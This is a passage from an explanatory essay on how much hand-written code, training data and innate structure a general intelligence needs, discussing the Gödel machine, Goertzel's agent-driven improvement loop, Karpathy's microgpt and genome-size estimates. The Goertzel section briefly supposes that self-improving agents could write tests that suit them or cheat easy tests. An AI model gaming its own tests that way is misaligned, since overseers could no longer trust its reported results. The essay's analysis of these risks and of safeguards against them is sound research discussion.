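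Thórisson and Yudkowsky therefore agree that a mind consists of many interdependent parts, but they draw different conclusions about the seed. Yudkowsky's seed is already a complete, if primitive, mind that people have to design, and they may never finish it if Thórisson is right about the limits of hand-building. Thórisson hoped that the interdependence would emerge from the interactions of very many small rules. Such a seed may never grow into a mind if Yudkowsky is right about how much specific design a mind needs.

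Developers of language models have since found a starting point that neither of them described. In 2002 Yudkowsky thought no existing AI could work out what two different implementations of the same data structure have in common, which language models now do routinely. These models are evidence for his expectation that an AI could become a useful programmer before it matched people in general, but against his view that people would first have to design the parts of a mind.

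### More ways to fail

The strongest objection to self-programming is that, without good principles to guide its changes, a self-programming system has more ways to go wrong than an ordinary program. Thórisson and colleagues conceded this point in their 2012 editorial and added that each further level of self-programming makes a system less stable and harder to analyse.

A self-programming system can damage the part of itself that detects faults, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually stays where it is, so a programmer can look for it. If one change in a hundred does harm that the system fails to notice, the chance of at least one such fault after a hundred changes is 63%, and the system may have built many later changes on top of it.

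The editorial replies that unforeseen changes in the world will defeat hand-written code. That may be true, but it doesn't show that anyone can find principles good enough to make self-programming work. Thórisson cited the interdependence of parts as an objection to hand-built systems, but it also makes self-programming harder, since a change that helps one part can easily harm another.

Designers have tried different ways to make sure that a program's changes to itself are improvements. AERA compares its models' predictions with what happens. Yudkowsky expected programmers to supply clear measures of performance while the AI was young, and to limit it at first to changing small parts of itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also worked on AERA, had proposed a much stricter standard, under which a machine would change itself only after proving mathematically that the change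 was worthwhile.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber first described the idea in 2003. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how to construct mathematical statements that refer to themselves. In Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, the machine starts with a hand-written program in two parts. One deals with the outside world, using any ordinary problem-solving method, even a poor one. The other, called the proof searcher, looks for improvements. Both run at the same time.

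The designers also give the machine a utility function, which is a formula for how well things are going. A typical one is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E means the average over the ways the environment might behave. A robot, for example, might receive a reward for each hour it keeps fuel in its tank. Searching for proofs leaves less time for other things, and the formula automatically accounts for that time.

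The axioms are the statements that the machine may take for granted in a proof. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, which inputs count as reward, and what the designers know about the environment. They include the standard rules of arithmetic and probability, so the machine can reason about uncertain events. They also contain the whole initial program, including the proof searcher. A program can contain a complete description of itself, just as some programs can print their own source code, so this creates no harmful circularity.

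The proof searcher then looks for two things together: a piece of new code, which Schmidhuber calls a switchprog, and a proof that running it would be better than carrying on. The statement to be proved has the form

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

The searcher runs short programs that generate proofs, giving simpler programs more time, instead of going through all proofs in order of length. It can add a line to a proof only by invoking an axiom, applying a valid rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something it has just read from its own memory. It therefore can't add a false line if the axioms are true.

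When the searcher completes a suitable proof in time, the machine runs the new code. This code can replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher and the rules for accepting later changes. A machine might first prove that a routine in its searcher could run twice as fast, then use the faster searcher to look for larger improvements. It could even replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement was useful according to the current one. Schmidhuber argues that this prevents the machine from changing the function just to assign itself imaginary rewards.

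### What the optimality theorem means

Schmidhuber proved that every change a Gödel machine makes is "globally optimal". The machine switches to new code only after proving that switching now is better than continuing to search. Since it may find a better change later if it keeps searching, the value of not switching already includes the value of everything it might find by waiting. The machine therefore can't get stuck by greedily accepting a small gain that rules out a larger one worth waiting for.

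A Gödel machine's change to itself is "optimal" only in the sense that making it is better than waiting for the same searcher to find something else, given the same axioms and resources. There could still be a far better change that this searcher would never have found. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever change, since a machine that finds no proof keeps its original program.

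The result also depends on the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, the machine can prove that a disastrous change is beneficial. Gödel's work implies that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass up improvements whose value it can't prove.

Löb's theorem creates a related difficulty. It implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove, as a general principle, that everything it proves is true. So if a successor would act on proofs from the same axioms, a Gödel machine can't justify installing it simply on the grounds that whatever the successor proves must be true. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013 and found only partial ways around it.

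### Why nobody has built a full one

Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, another AERA researcher, worked on practical designs in the early 2010s, but nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Much of the difficulty is in the search. As problems get harder, the running time of Schmidhuber's searcher grows no faster than that of the best method it could run, but it can still be longer by an enormous constant factor.

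Suppose the searcher writes its proof-generating programs in a language with ten instructions. A program of 20 instructions then gets about 1 part in 10²⁰ of the search time. At a billion steps a second, the searcher could take around 3,000 years to run that program for a single step. Schmidhuber hoped that the machine would reduce such factors by improving its own searcher, but it has to find the first improvement with the original, slow searcher.

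Better methods for finding proofs would help, but someone must also state the claim in a form that can be proved. It may be easy to prove that a sorting routine could run twice as fast, but it is much harder to prove that a robot would earn more reward over its lifetime by recognising faces differently, since this depends on which faces it will meet and in what light. The designers would need axioms that describe those conditions well enough to settle the question. If they could write such axioms for everything that matters, they would have done much of the work they wanted the machine to do.

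Schmidhuber answered that people face the same limits, and that if a change can't be proved useful, "humans cannot do much either". This is his least convincing reply, because engineers routinely try changes they haven't proved useful, measure the results, and keep the ones that work. Schmidhuber's own programs from the 1990s did something similar, undoing their changes unless their rate of reward had gone up.

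He had a good reason for wanting something better than testing. A change to how a machine behaves over its whole life could take a whole life to test, leaving the machine no time to use the result. A proof, if the machine can find one, lets it skip the test. But most useful changes to complicated software seem to be ones that people can test, at least roughly, and can't prove. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proofs with tests.

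### Goertzel's programme

Ben Goertzel, who has long advocated research on general intelligence, also relies on tests. At a 2026 conference in San Francisco, he met many people who had asked groups of coding agents to download research papers, including his own, and combine them into a general intelligence. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement and ASI is artificial superintelligence), Goertzel (2026) argued that this was the beginning of a workable method. But he thought it hopeless to combine dozens of ideas at once, because each needs a lot of adjustment before it works outside a small test.

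Goertzel's alternative begins with a group of agents that he calls an OmegaHive. Each agent combines a language model, a store of structured knowledge, and programs that reason over that knowledge. The agents choose one mechanism from the research literature, such as a new way to direct attention, write the code, and add it to a copy of the system. They compare the copy with the original under the same conditions, adjust it, and adopt the mechanism, set it aside, or reject it. They repeat this with the next mechanism, and he expects the improved agents to do each round better than the last.

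If the parts of a mind depend on each other, as Thórisson assumes in his first premise, twenty mechanisms might work well together even though any nineteen of them would not. A process that tests mechanisms one at a time would then discard good ones. Goertzel replied to this objection that a worthwhile mechanism should improve at least some measurements on its own, even if its full benefit appears only later. He would also test some mechanisms in combination. Three mechanisms give eight versions to compare, including the one with none of them, but twenty give over a million, so his agents could test only a small fraction.

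The method also needs good tests, and Goertzel admitted that his team didn't yet have them. He proposed ten simulated environments, including a maze, a software repository and a virtual science laboratory, and suggested that the agents could build these too. The agents might then write tests that happen to suit them. Goertzel's precautions include holding back some problems until the code is final and running deliberately bad agents to check that they score badly. A fixed program that the learning parts can't overrule would decide what the agents may do. People would still choose the direction of the work and help when the agents got stuck.

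Goertzel's seed is not small in Thórisson's sense. It includes a language model, which takes a huge amount of data and computation to train, and a library of mechanisms that researchers have spent decades designing. His team is already trying early versions of the loop, but he calls the expected acceleration a hypothesis. He accepts that it could stall because the agents write unreliable code, because the mechanisms don't work well together, or because the tests are too expensive or too easy to cheat.

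## The case for a short learning program and a large amount of data

John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake, thinks one person could conceivably write the code for general intelligence. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 that it would probably take "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions". Boehm's formula for complex systems gives about 11 person-years for 20,000 lines and 33 for 50,000. That is a lot for one programmer, but far less than the 3,000 person-years Turing estimated.

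Carmack bet that fewer than six important ideas were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. He didn't know what they were but suspected that researchers had published early versions and then forgotten them. He expected these ideas, with plenty of data and graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once), to produce something that people could educate, much as Turing had hoped to educate his child machine. He put the chance of "signs of life" by 2030 at 55 to 60%.

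This was an experienced programmer's guess, and he didn't explain how he arrived at the number of lines. He also wasn't describing language models. He said that the systems of 2022 were not close to "a being" that keeps learning throughout its life. By 2025 he was running his own AI company, Keen Technologies, and had built a robot that played a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. According to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he thought researchers had become too comfortable with simulations that pause until the program acts.

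### The Bitter Lesson

The general argument for short programs comes from Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which describes a pattern that repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, and it soon works better. Later the gains level off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes it.

He explains that a research project lasts a few years, during which the available computing power hardly seems to change, so adding human knowledge looks like the best approach. Over a longer period, computation becomes far cheaper. Search and learning can use the extra computation, but hand-coded knowledge mostly can't, and it also complicates the program.

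Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

Sutton agrees with Allen and Greaves that the contents of a mind are enormously complicated. They concluded that scientists would need a long time to understand those contents. Sutton concluded that programmers should write only the methods that let a machine find and store the contents for itself, rather than try to write them down.

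Cyc's history fits Sutton's argument well. His own examples are less decisive than they look, because in all four fields a machine could easily check its answers against who won the game or what a person had said. The systems also still relied on some human knowledge. The builders of the 1997 chess machine tuned much of its method for scoring positions by hand, and Sutton allows that modern vision systems still use convolution, which assumes that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. The examples support building less into a program, but they don't show how little is enough, and people who study animals' innate structure think quite a lot has to be built in.

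### Weights as software

Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI work at Tesla, described what programmers would do instead in *Software 2.0*, published in November 2017, about sixteen months before Sutton's essay. He called hand-written code Software 1.0 and the weights of a neural network Software 2.0. A Software 2.0 programmer collects examples of the desired behaviour and writes a rough skeleton of the program, the network's architecture. Training then searches for weights that make the network behave like the examples. Karpathy compared this to compiling, with the data as source code and the trained network as the finished program.

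This also changes how programmers fix mistakes. If a vision system misreads road signs half covered in snow, they add labelled pictures of snowy signs and train it again instead of writing a rule about snow. Karpathy expected the method to spread because, for many real problems, collecting examples is much easier than writing the program. He admitted that people would often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understood and a 99% accurate one they didn't.

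Karpathy expected Software 2.0 to take over wherever programmers could test a program repeatedly with little effort but couldn't easily design it. That condition is sensible, but he surprisingly ended by writing that general intelligence will "certainly be written in Software 2.0", without showing that anyone can test for general intelligence that easily.

### How training produces behaviour nobody wrote

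In February 2026 Karpathy, in *microgpt*, published a complete program for training and running a small language model in 200 lines of Python, with no outside libraries. An earlier version had 243 lines, according to *The Illustrated MicroGPT*, before he simplified the part that calculates slopes. The program learns from about 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones. It works like this:

1. It creates a network of 4,192 weights and sets them to small random numbers.
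2. It takes a name, such as "emma". At each position, the network uses the letters so far to give a probability to each of 27 possible next symbols (the 26 letters and a marker for the end of the name).
3. It calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. If the network gave the correct symbol a probability p, the loss is −ln p. A network that thinks all 27 symbols equally likely has a loss of 3.3, and one that is certain of the right answer has a loss of 0.
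4. It works backwards through the calculation to find each weight's slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. This is backpropagation.
5. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, then goes on to another name. It does this 1,000 times.

The basic rule for the fifth step is gradient descent:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

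Karpathy illustrates the slopes with a formula that has only two adjustable numbers, L = ab + a. If a is 2 and b is 3, L is 8, and the slopes are 4 for a and 2 for b. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent changes a to 1.96 and b to 2.98, which lowers L to about 7.80. His program uses a refinement of gradient descent called Adam, which also takes recent slopes into account.

Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Testing each weight separately in a network of 100 billion weights would take 100 billion runs for a single update. Gradient descent therefore avoids most of the computation that blind guessing would need. It works because a small change to a weight usually makes a small change to the output. Ordinary code lacks this property, since a programmer can't change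 a line of C++ by 0.001 and check whether the program improves slightly.

The training signal also carries much more information than the rewards and punishments Turing worried about, which convey at most one bit each. Large language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of about 100,000. The correct token can therefore give an untrained model up to about 17 bits, and ordinary text supplies it without a teacher.

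After about a minute on Karpathy's laptop, the loss falls to around 2.37. The network now typically gives the correct symbol a probability of about 9%, up from 4%, and produces names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan". It mostly avoids putting three consonants in a row, a pattern that is rare in real names, although nobody wrote a rule for this.

That is a very modest skill, but developers of large language models run essentially the same loop with far more weights and trillions of tokens of text. Some of that text contains worked algebra, and a network that can do some algebra will predict the next line better than one that can't. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that carry out some of the steps, although the training code contains nothing about algebra. Developers then train the model on selected conversations, and finally on its own answers, scored by people, another model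 or an ordinary program.

Karpathy has written several small programs of this kind. nanoGPT, the first in the table below, has about 600 lines (Willison, 2023), and nanochat, a complete chat system, has about 8,000 (Willison, 2025).

| Program | Date | Lines | Outside libraries | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | January 2023 | about 600 | PyTorch and others | trains medium-sized language models |
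| nanochat | October 2025 | about 8,000 | PyTorch and others | trains a simple chatbot for about $100 and runs it |
| microgpt | February 2026 | 200 | none | learns to make up first names |

In a January 2026 post that Willison quoted, Karpathy reported that nanochat could train a model that beats the overall test score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for about $73. He estimated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Some of that 600-fold saving comes from better chips and some from better training methods, which still fit in a program that one person can read.

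### The size of the code and the size of the weights

A model's weights can grow enormously while the central algorithm stays the same length. In microgpt, the weights and the code take up roughly 8 kilobytes each. At 16 bits each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes. A program of 10,000 lines, at 40 bytes a line, takes up 400 kilobytes, so those weights are 500,000 times larger than the code.

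The ratio overstates how much training adds, because weights can take up space without containing anything useful. An untrained network of 100 billion random weights also fills 200 gigabytes, but it can't perform any useful task. A few lines of code could recreate it from the random number generator's seed, so its description length is tiny.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a language model's weights can hold. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns, so the models could predict them only by memorising them. As they added more data, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

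*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2024) found a lower figure for facts, such as which city is a country's capital. Models stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, even after the weights were reduced to 8 bits each. By these two estimates, 100 billion weights hold at most 25 to 45 gigabytes of information, or about 60,000 to 110,000 times as much as the 10,000-line program.

Much of that information may have little to do with intelligence. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) distinguishes skills such as reasoning, which better training can pack into fewer weights, from facts that a model can't work out. If a club might have been founded in any of 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits, however clever the model is.

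Li tested this with 1,400 factual questions, many of them about obscure institutions and researchers. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer models did not recall significantly more than older ones of the same size. Li contrasts this result with claims that models now need far fewer weights to reach a given score on general tests. The study is a single preprint and doesn't measure how many weights a model uses for reasoning. But a model with a search tool can look up a club's founding date, as a person can, so the weights needed for general intelligence could be a small part of the total.

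Description length also shows where the information comes from. Anyone with the training code, the data and the random starting number could in principle repeat the training and get the same weights, so the description length of the weights can't be much greater than that of all three combined. Since the code and the starting number are small, nearly all the remaining information in the weights must come from the data. Carmack's view that *programmers* need to write very little is therefore compatible with a mind that takes a great deal of information to specify.

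### Whether training is self-modification

In a 2012 editorial, Thórisson and colleagues excluded ordinary parameter adjustment from self-programming but included reinforcement learning, because a policy, or rule for choosing actions, is a kind of program. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, in which the policy consists of parameters called weights. The editorial's definition therefore both includes and excludes this training.

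Karpathy's view that weights are code removes that difficulty, since any training run then writes a program. But a program can write another program without modifying itself, as a compiler does when it translates a payroll system. In ordinary training, hand-written code updates the weights and is not changed by them.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) use "self-improvement" more broadly and classify methods by what the system can change. Gradient descent on a fixed dataset changes only the weights. A model that learns from its own answers also changes its training data, and if it grades those answers, it changes its objective as well. They put systems that alter their own architecture or learning algorithm in a separate category. Coding agents that rewrite training code would belong there. They describe full recursive self-improvement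 as still theoretical.

If all training counts as self-modification, self-modifying programs have already replaced hand-written code in fields such as translation and speech recognition. Otherwise, language models have succeeded by a different method, and their success is no evidence that the seed programs proposed by Thórisson or Yudkowsky would develop into general intelligence.

The narrower definition is more useful for predicting runaway improvement. A training program normally applies the same kind of update on its last day as on its first, however capable the model has become, so better weights don't give it a better learning algorithm. The main complication is that large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, a form of learning that training produced. But this doesn't change the weights, so the model loses what it learned when the conversation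 ends unless other software saves it.

### What the short program leaves out

Clark (2022) posted Carmack's claim to a mailing list in *The code for AGI will be simple*. Telmo Menezes replied that a few lines of modern Python draw on decades of other programmers' work, and asked how many lines of code were in the Linux kernel. It now has about 32.4 million, and developers train most large models on computers that run Linux. PyTorch, the library that nanochat uses for its calculations, has more than a million lines.

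In one sense microgpt answers this objection, since it needs no such library. Karpathy describes everything beyond its 200 lines as "just efficiency", but training a large model would be impractical without that efficiency. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and by that count microgpt performs around 3 million useful operations a second on his laptop. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion tokens, needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take roughly 13 billion years at microgpt's speed.

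The short program therefore needs a great deal of other code to be useful in practice. Carmack's figure is misleading as an estimate of all the software that general intelligence requires. It is a better estimate of what programmers still have to invent, because Linux and PyTorch already exist and nobody had to understand minds to write them. Even the kernel's 1.6 gigabytes of files are small compared with 200 gigabytes of weights.

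Preparing the data is a more serious omission. Developers have to remove duplicates, filter out poor text and decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include. For reinforcement learning they also need test environments, such as a software repository with a bug and a program that checks whether the model has fixed it. Carmack similarly complained that programmers had written a separate reward function for each Atari game that systems learned to play. The leading companies don't publish all of this code, so outsiders can't tell whether there are tens of thousands of lines or millions.

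People also wrote most of the data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 85,000 years to read that much text. The programmers didn't have to describe human knowledge because billions of other people had already done so in writing. This works well for subjects people write about a lot, but it is less clear where a machine would get equivalent data for skills people rarely record.

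### What the results of 2026 show

Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks used in computer vision, considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published in the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. He has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that machines should learn to predict what will happen from video and other sensory data. His alternative would also learn most of what it knows, so his objection is to language models and not to short learning programs in general.

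The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees with Carmack's side more deeply. He has argued for decades that neural networks are unreliable on problems that differ too much from their training data, and that they need built-in machinery for handling symbols and rules. According to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026), he disputed in September that OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was a general intelligence.

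ARC-AGI-3 is a test of how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the test came out in March.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September on the harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. A harness is the code that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The better harness added 37 percentage points, so the higher score is not due to the weights alone.

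Scores in mathematics have risen almost as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch had by then corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set to 43, as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But corrections to the test can't account for most of the rise.

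These results count against any claim that trained networks can do little more than repeat their data. A weaker form of Marcus's view is still tenable, because developers can train models on similar games and problems, and the gap between the two harnesses shows that hand-designed code still helps. The results are less relevant to LeCun's objection, because neither test involves moving around in the physical world. Both tests also have exact rules for scoring an answer, and neither requires a model to keep learning on the same job for months, the ability Carmack found missing in 2022. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

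## The case that innate structure must be specified, and how much of it there is

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks that animals' brains contain a great deal of mechanism at birth, whereas Turing hoped that an infant's brain would contain very little. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) pointed out that a colt can walk within hours of being born and that spiders are born ready to hunt, though neither has had time to learn much.

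Most successful neural networks at the time learned from labelled examples. One that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million such examples. A child given one every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many, and no parent labels things that often. LeCun and others concluded that children learn mainly from unlabelled experience, perhaps by a powerful undiscovered method. Zador doubted that even a very clever method would be enough, because many animals cope well after 100,000 seconds of life, little more than a day.

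He argued that animals inherit most of their behaviour instead. Closely related species of deer mice, for example, dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Evolution has a reason to favour inherited skills, since a young animal can die while it is learning. Zador imagined one species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, and another that starts at 50% and takes a month to catch up. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a later paper from Zador's group, give a formula for the difference this makes:

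chance of being alive at the next step = chance of being alive now × [1 − α(1 − c)]

Here c is the proportion of the time the animal does the right thing, and α measures how dangerous its mistakes are. Suppose each step is a day, α is 0.05, and the second, slower species improves steadily over 30 days. Then 97% of the first species survive the month, compared with about two-thirds of the second. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that the formula doesn't explain why human babies are helpless for so long.

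Animals still have to learn whatever changes too fast for evolution to follow. A fruit-eater might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to find out where the local ones are. Rats inherit the ability to make maps of their surroundings but have to learn what goes on them. They have brain cells that respond to particular places, and these cells start forming a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest.

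### What human infants start with

Gary Marcus, whose view of neural networks came up in the previous section, collected evidence of the same kind about people. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, draws heavily on the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who thinks infants have at least six systems of "core knowledge". These deal with:

- objects and how they move
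- agents, their intentions and their actions
- social beings and how they engage with each other
- approximate number
- distance and direction, for finding the way
- shape, for recognising things

Spelke suspects there aren't many more systems, because an infant with dozens would need a lot of information just to work out which one to use.

Some of the evidence comes from newborns, who can distinguish speech from closely matched artificial sounds. Marcus thinks too little of the relevant detail reaches the womb for them to have learned this there. A 2017 study reported that even fetuses react differently to upright and inverted face patterns, but other scientists have criticised its methods. The best evidence that a brain can assemble itself comes from mice genetically altered so that their neurons couldn't release chemical signals to one another. Experience had almost no way of shaping these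 brains, yet their basic structure at birth was normal.

Other evidence is weaker. A four-month-old who seems surprised when an object vanishes has already been awake for about a thousand hours. Marcus also cites research by Justin and Samantha Wood showing that newly hatched chicks can recognise faces. The Woods' laboratory has since trained a general-purpose vision network on simulated views from inside a chick's enclosure, and reported in 2023 that the network learned to recognise objects from new angles, as real chicks do. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (2024), simulated fish with a general learning method and a reward for curiosity began to swim in groups. So an ability that appears early may come from fast learning in a simple environment. That explanation is much harder to believe for a colt's walking or a mouse's burrow.

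### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that its program AlphaGo Zero had mastered the board game Go "without human knowledge", starting from a blank slate. Its successor AlphaZero did the same for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Many people took these programs as proof that learning needs almost no built-in structure.

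Marcus listed what DeepMind's programmers had built in. They supplied the rules and the board layout, and they wrote the tree search, which explores possible moves and replies and keeps statistics on how well each line turns out. They used convolution, as vision systems do. AlphaGo Zero also had a routine that exploited the symmetry of a Go board, which looks the same after a quarter turn. The programmers left this routine out for chess, where it would have hurt performance.

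To make the comparison clearer, Marcus described cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Marcus distinguishes innate algorithms (a), innate ways of representing information (r), innate knowledge (k) and experience (e). A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games came closer to this than AlphaZero did, since it started with only the screen, the score and the joystick. Marcus suspected that the Atari program would have failed at Go, and concluded that AlphaZero owed part of its success to its extra structure. DeepMind hadn't published a test of this, so he was guessing.

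MuZero, a later DeepMind program, provides more mixed evidence. It learned how each game worked and used that knowledge to plan, instead of relying on a hand-written copy of the rules. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games, and the same method also did extremely well on Atari games. Marcus had wrongly expected that a program able to handle both kinds of game would need more innate machinery than either earlier program. But DeepMind's programmers still wrote the tree search, which he had considered the most important piece.

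Marcus proposed ten things that a general intelligence might need from the start, including representations of objects, a grasp of causality, and the distinction between a kind of thing and an individual example of it. In a 2017 debate with him, LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus later added time, which he had forgotten to include.

These items, such as "causality", are too general to tell a programmer what code to write, and Cyc's staff never finished filling in such details. Marcus acknowledges that nobody has systematically tested which kinds of innate knowledge help across many problems. Zador hoped that maps of brains would reveal useful wiring rules. In 2025 a large collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 500 million synapses, the connections between neurons. But the map comes from an adult mouse, so it doesn't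 show which wiring the mouse inherited and which changed as it learned.

If Zador and Marcus are right, a network that starts from random weights lacks innate structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and nobody yet knows how to write that structure down. We can at least estimate how long the description would be.

### How much a genome can hold

Kurzweil attempted this at a conference in August 2010. A reader quoted the later steps of his calculation on Slashdot, and the whole of it runs as follows:

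1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, so it takes 2 bits, and the total is 6 billion bits or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounded this up to 800 million.
2. Much of the genome is repetitive, so it can be compressed to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. This is equivalent to about a million lines of code, at 25 bytes a line.

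The second step is doubtful as he described it. He meant lossless compression, but programs designed to compress DNA losslessly still need around 1.6 bits per base pair, or about 600 million bytes for the genome. The figure of 50 million bytes is more plausible as an estimate of how much of the genome matters. In 2014 a group at Oxford compared species and estimated that natural selection preserves about 8% of human DNA, or around 60 million bytes.

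The third step is a guess, since genes that help build the brain usually do other jobs too. Marcus cites studies in which over 90% of human genes are active during brain development. But even if all 50 million bytes concern the brain, the estimate only doubles.

By Boehm's formula, a large company could afford to write a program of a million lines if its staff knew what to write.

The genome looks very small next to the brain it helps to build. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. Specifying which of the 10¹¹ neurons a synapse leads to takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Doing this for every synapse would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

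| What is being stored | Size |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's estimate for the brain's inherited design | 25 megabytes |
| Human genome, uncompressed | 750 megabytes |
| 100 billion network weights at 16 bits each | 200 gigabytes |
| List of the brain's connections | 460 terabytes |

The list is about 600,000 times the size of the raw genome and 18 million times Kurzweil's 25 megabytes. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It affects mammals but not every animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a full table of its connections would take at most 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million.

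*Lost in translation* gets a smaller gap by using a deliberately low estimate of one bit per synapse, which makes the wiring about 17,000 times the size of the genome. On either estimate, the genome is far too small to list a human brain's connections one by one, so it has to contain rules for making them. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would be enough to wire a grid of any size.

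AI researchers have to supply less innate structure than the full 460 terabytes. Most of the 460 terabytes encodes the exact position of each synapse, and many of these positions must be random or learned, because the genome is too small to make them the same in every person.

Zador also suggests that the bottleneck is useful, because rules that have to be short are more likely to work in new situations. He points out that a species of lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could have given us a bigger one. This is weak evidence, since most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences that seem to add little information.

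### What development adds

PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, attacked Kurzweil's calculation within days. In *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* (2010), he described the genome as a collection of molecular tools and some conditional logic. In a version for programmers, which Gizmodo carried under the same title, he wrote, "The genome is not the program; it's the data." Cells use the molecular tools as they respond to one another and to their surroundings, and a brain gradually forms through a huge number of these interactions, only a tiny fraction of which biologists understand. Anyone starting from the genome, he argued, would have to simulate all of this.

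Kurzweil answered that he had never suggested working out the brain from its genome. He had used the genome only to show that the inherited design has a manageable size. He argued that development can make a brain much more intricate than its genome, but all the inherited information has to fit in the genome.

Both men have a point, which becomes clearer with a result from the theory of description length. Suppose that a cell can build a brain from a description of length L(cell), and that an engineer wants a description that runs on an ordinary computer. The shortest one satisfies

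L(computer) ≤ L(cell) + c

where c is the length of a program that makes the computer behave like the cell and its surroundings. This supports Kurzweil because c is the same for a human, a mouse or an oak tree. Chemistry doesn't contain a hidden plan for human brains in particular. The egg cell is inherited too, but the mother's genome specifies most of its machinery.

Myers's objection matters when someone tries to write the software. A programmer who doesn't have a cell must either simulate one or find a substitute, and Kurzweil's million lines don't include the code for either. The basic equations of chemistry fit on a page, so c might be small in principle, but solving them for every molecule in a growing embryo is far beyond any computer. Simpler rules about how cells behave would take much less computation, but they would make the program longer, and biologists don't know most of them.

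Myers correctly predicted that in 2020 no computer would be able to work out everything an unknown protein does from its sequence. By the end of that year, however, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins accurately. It learned its weights from shapes that laboratories had already measured, so it is an example of training replacing a chemical calculation that is too large for anyone to run.

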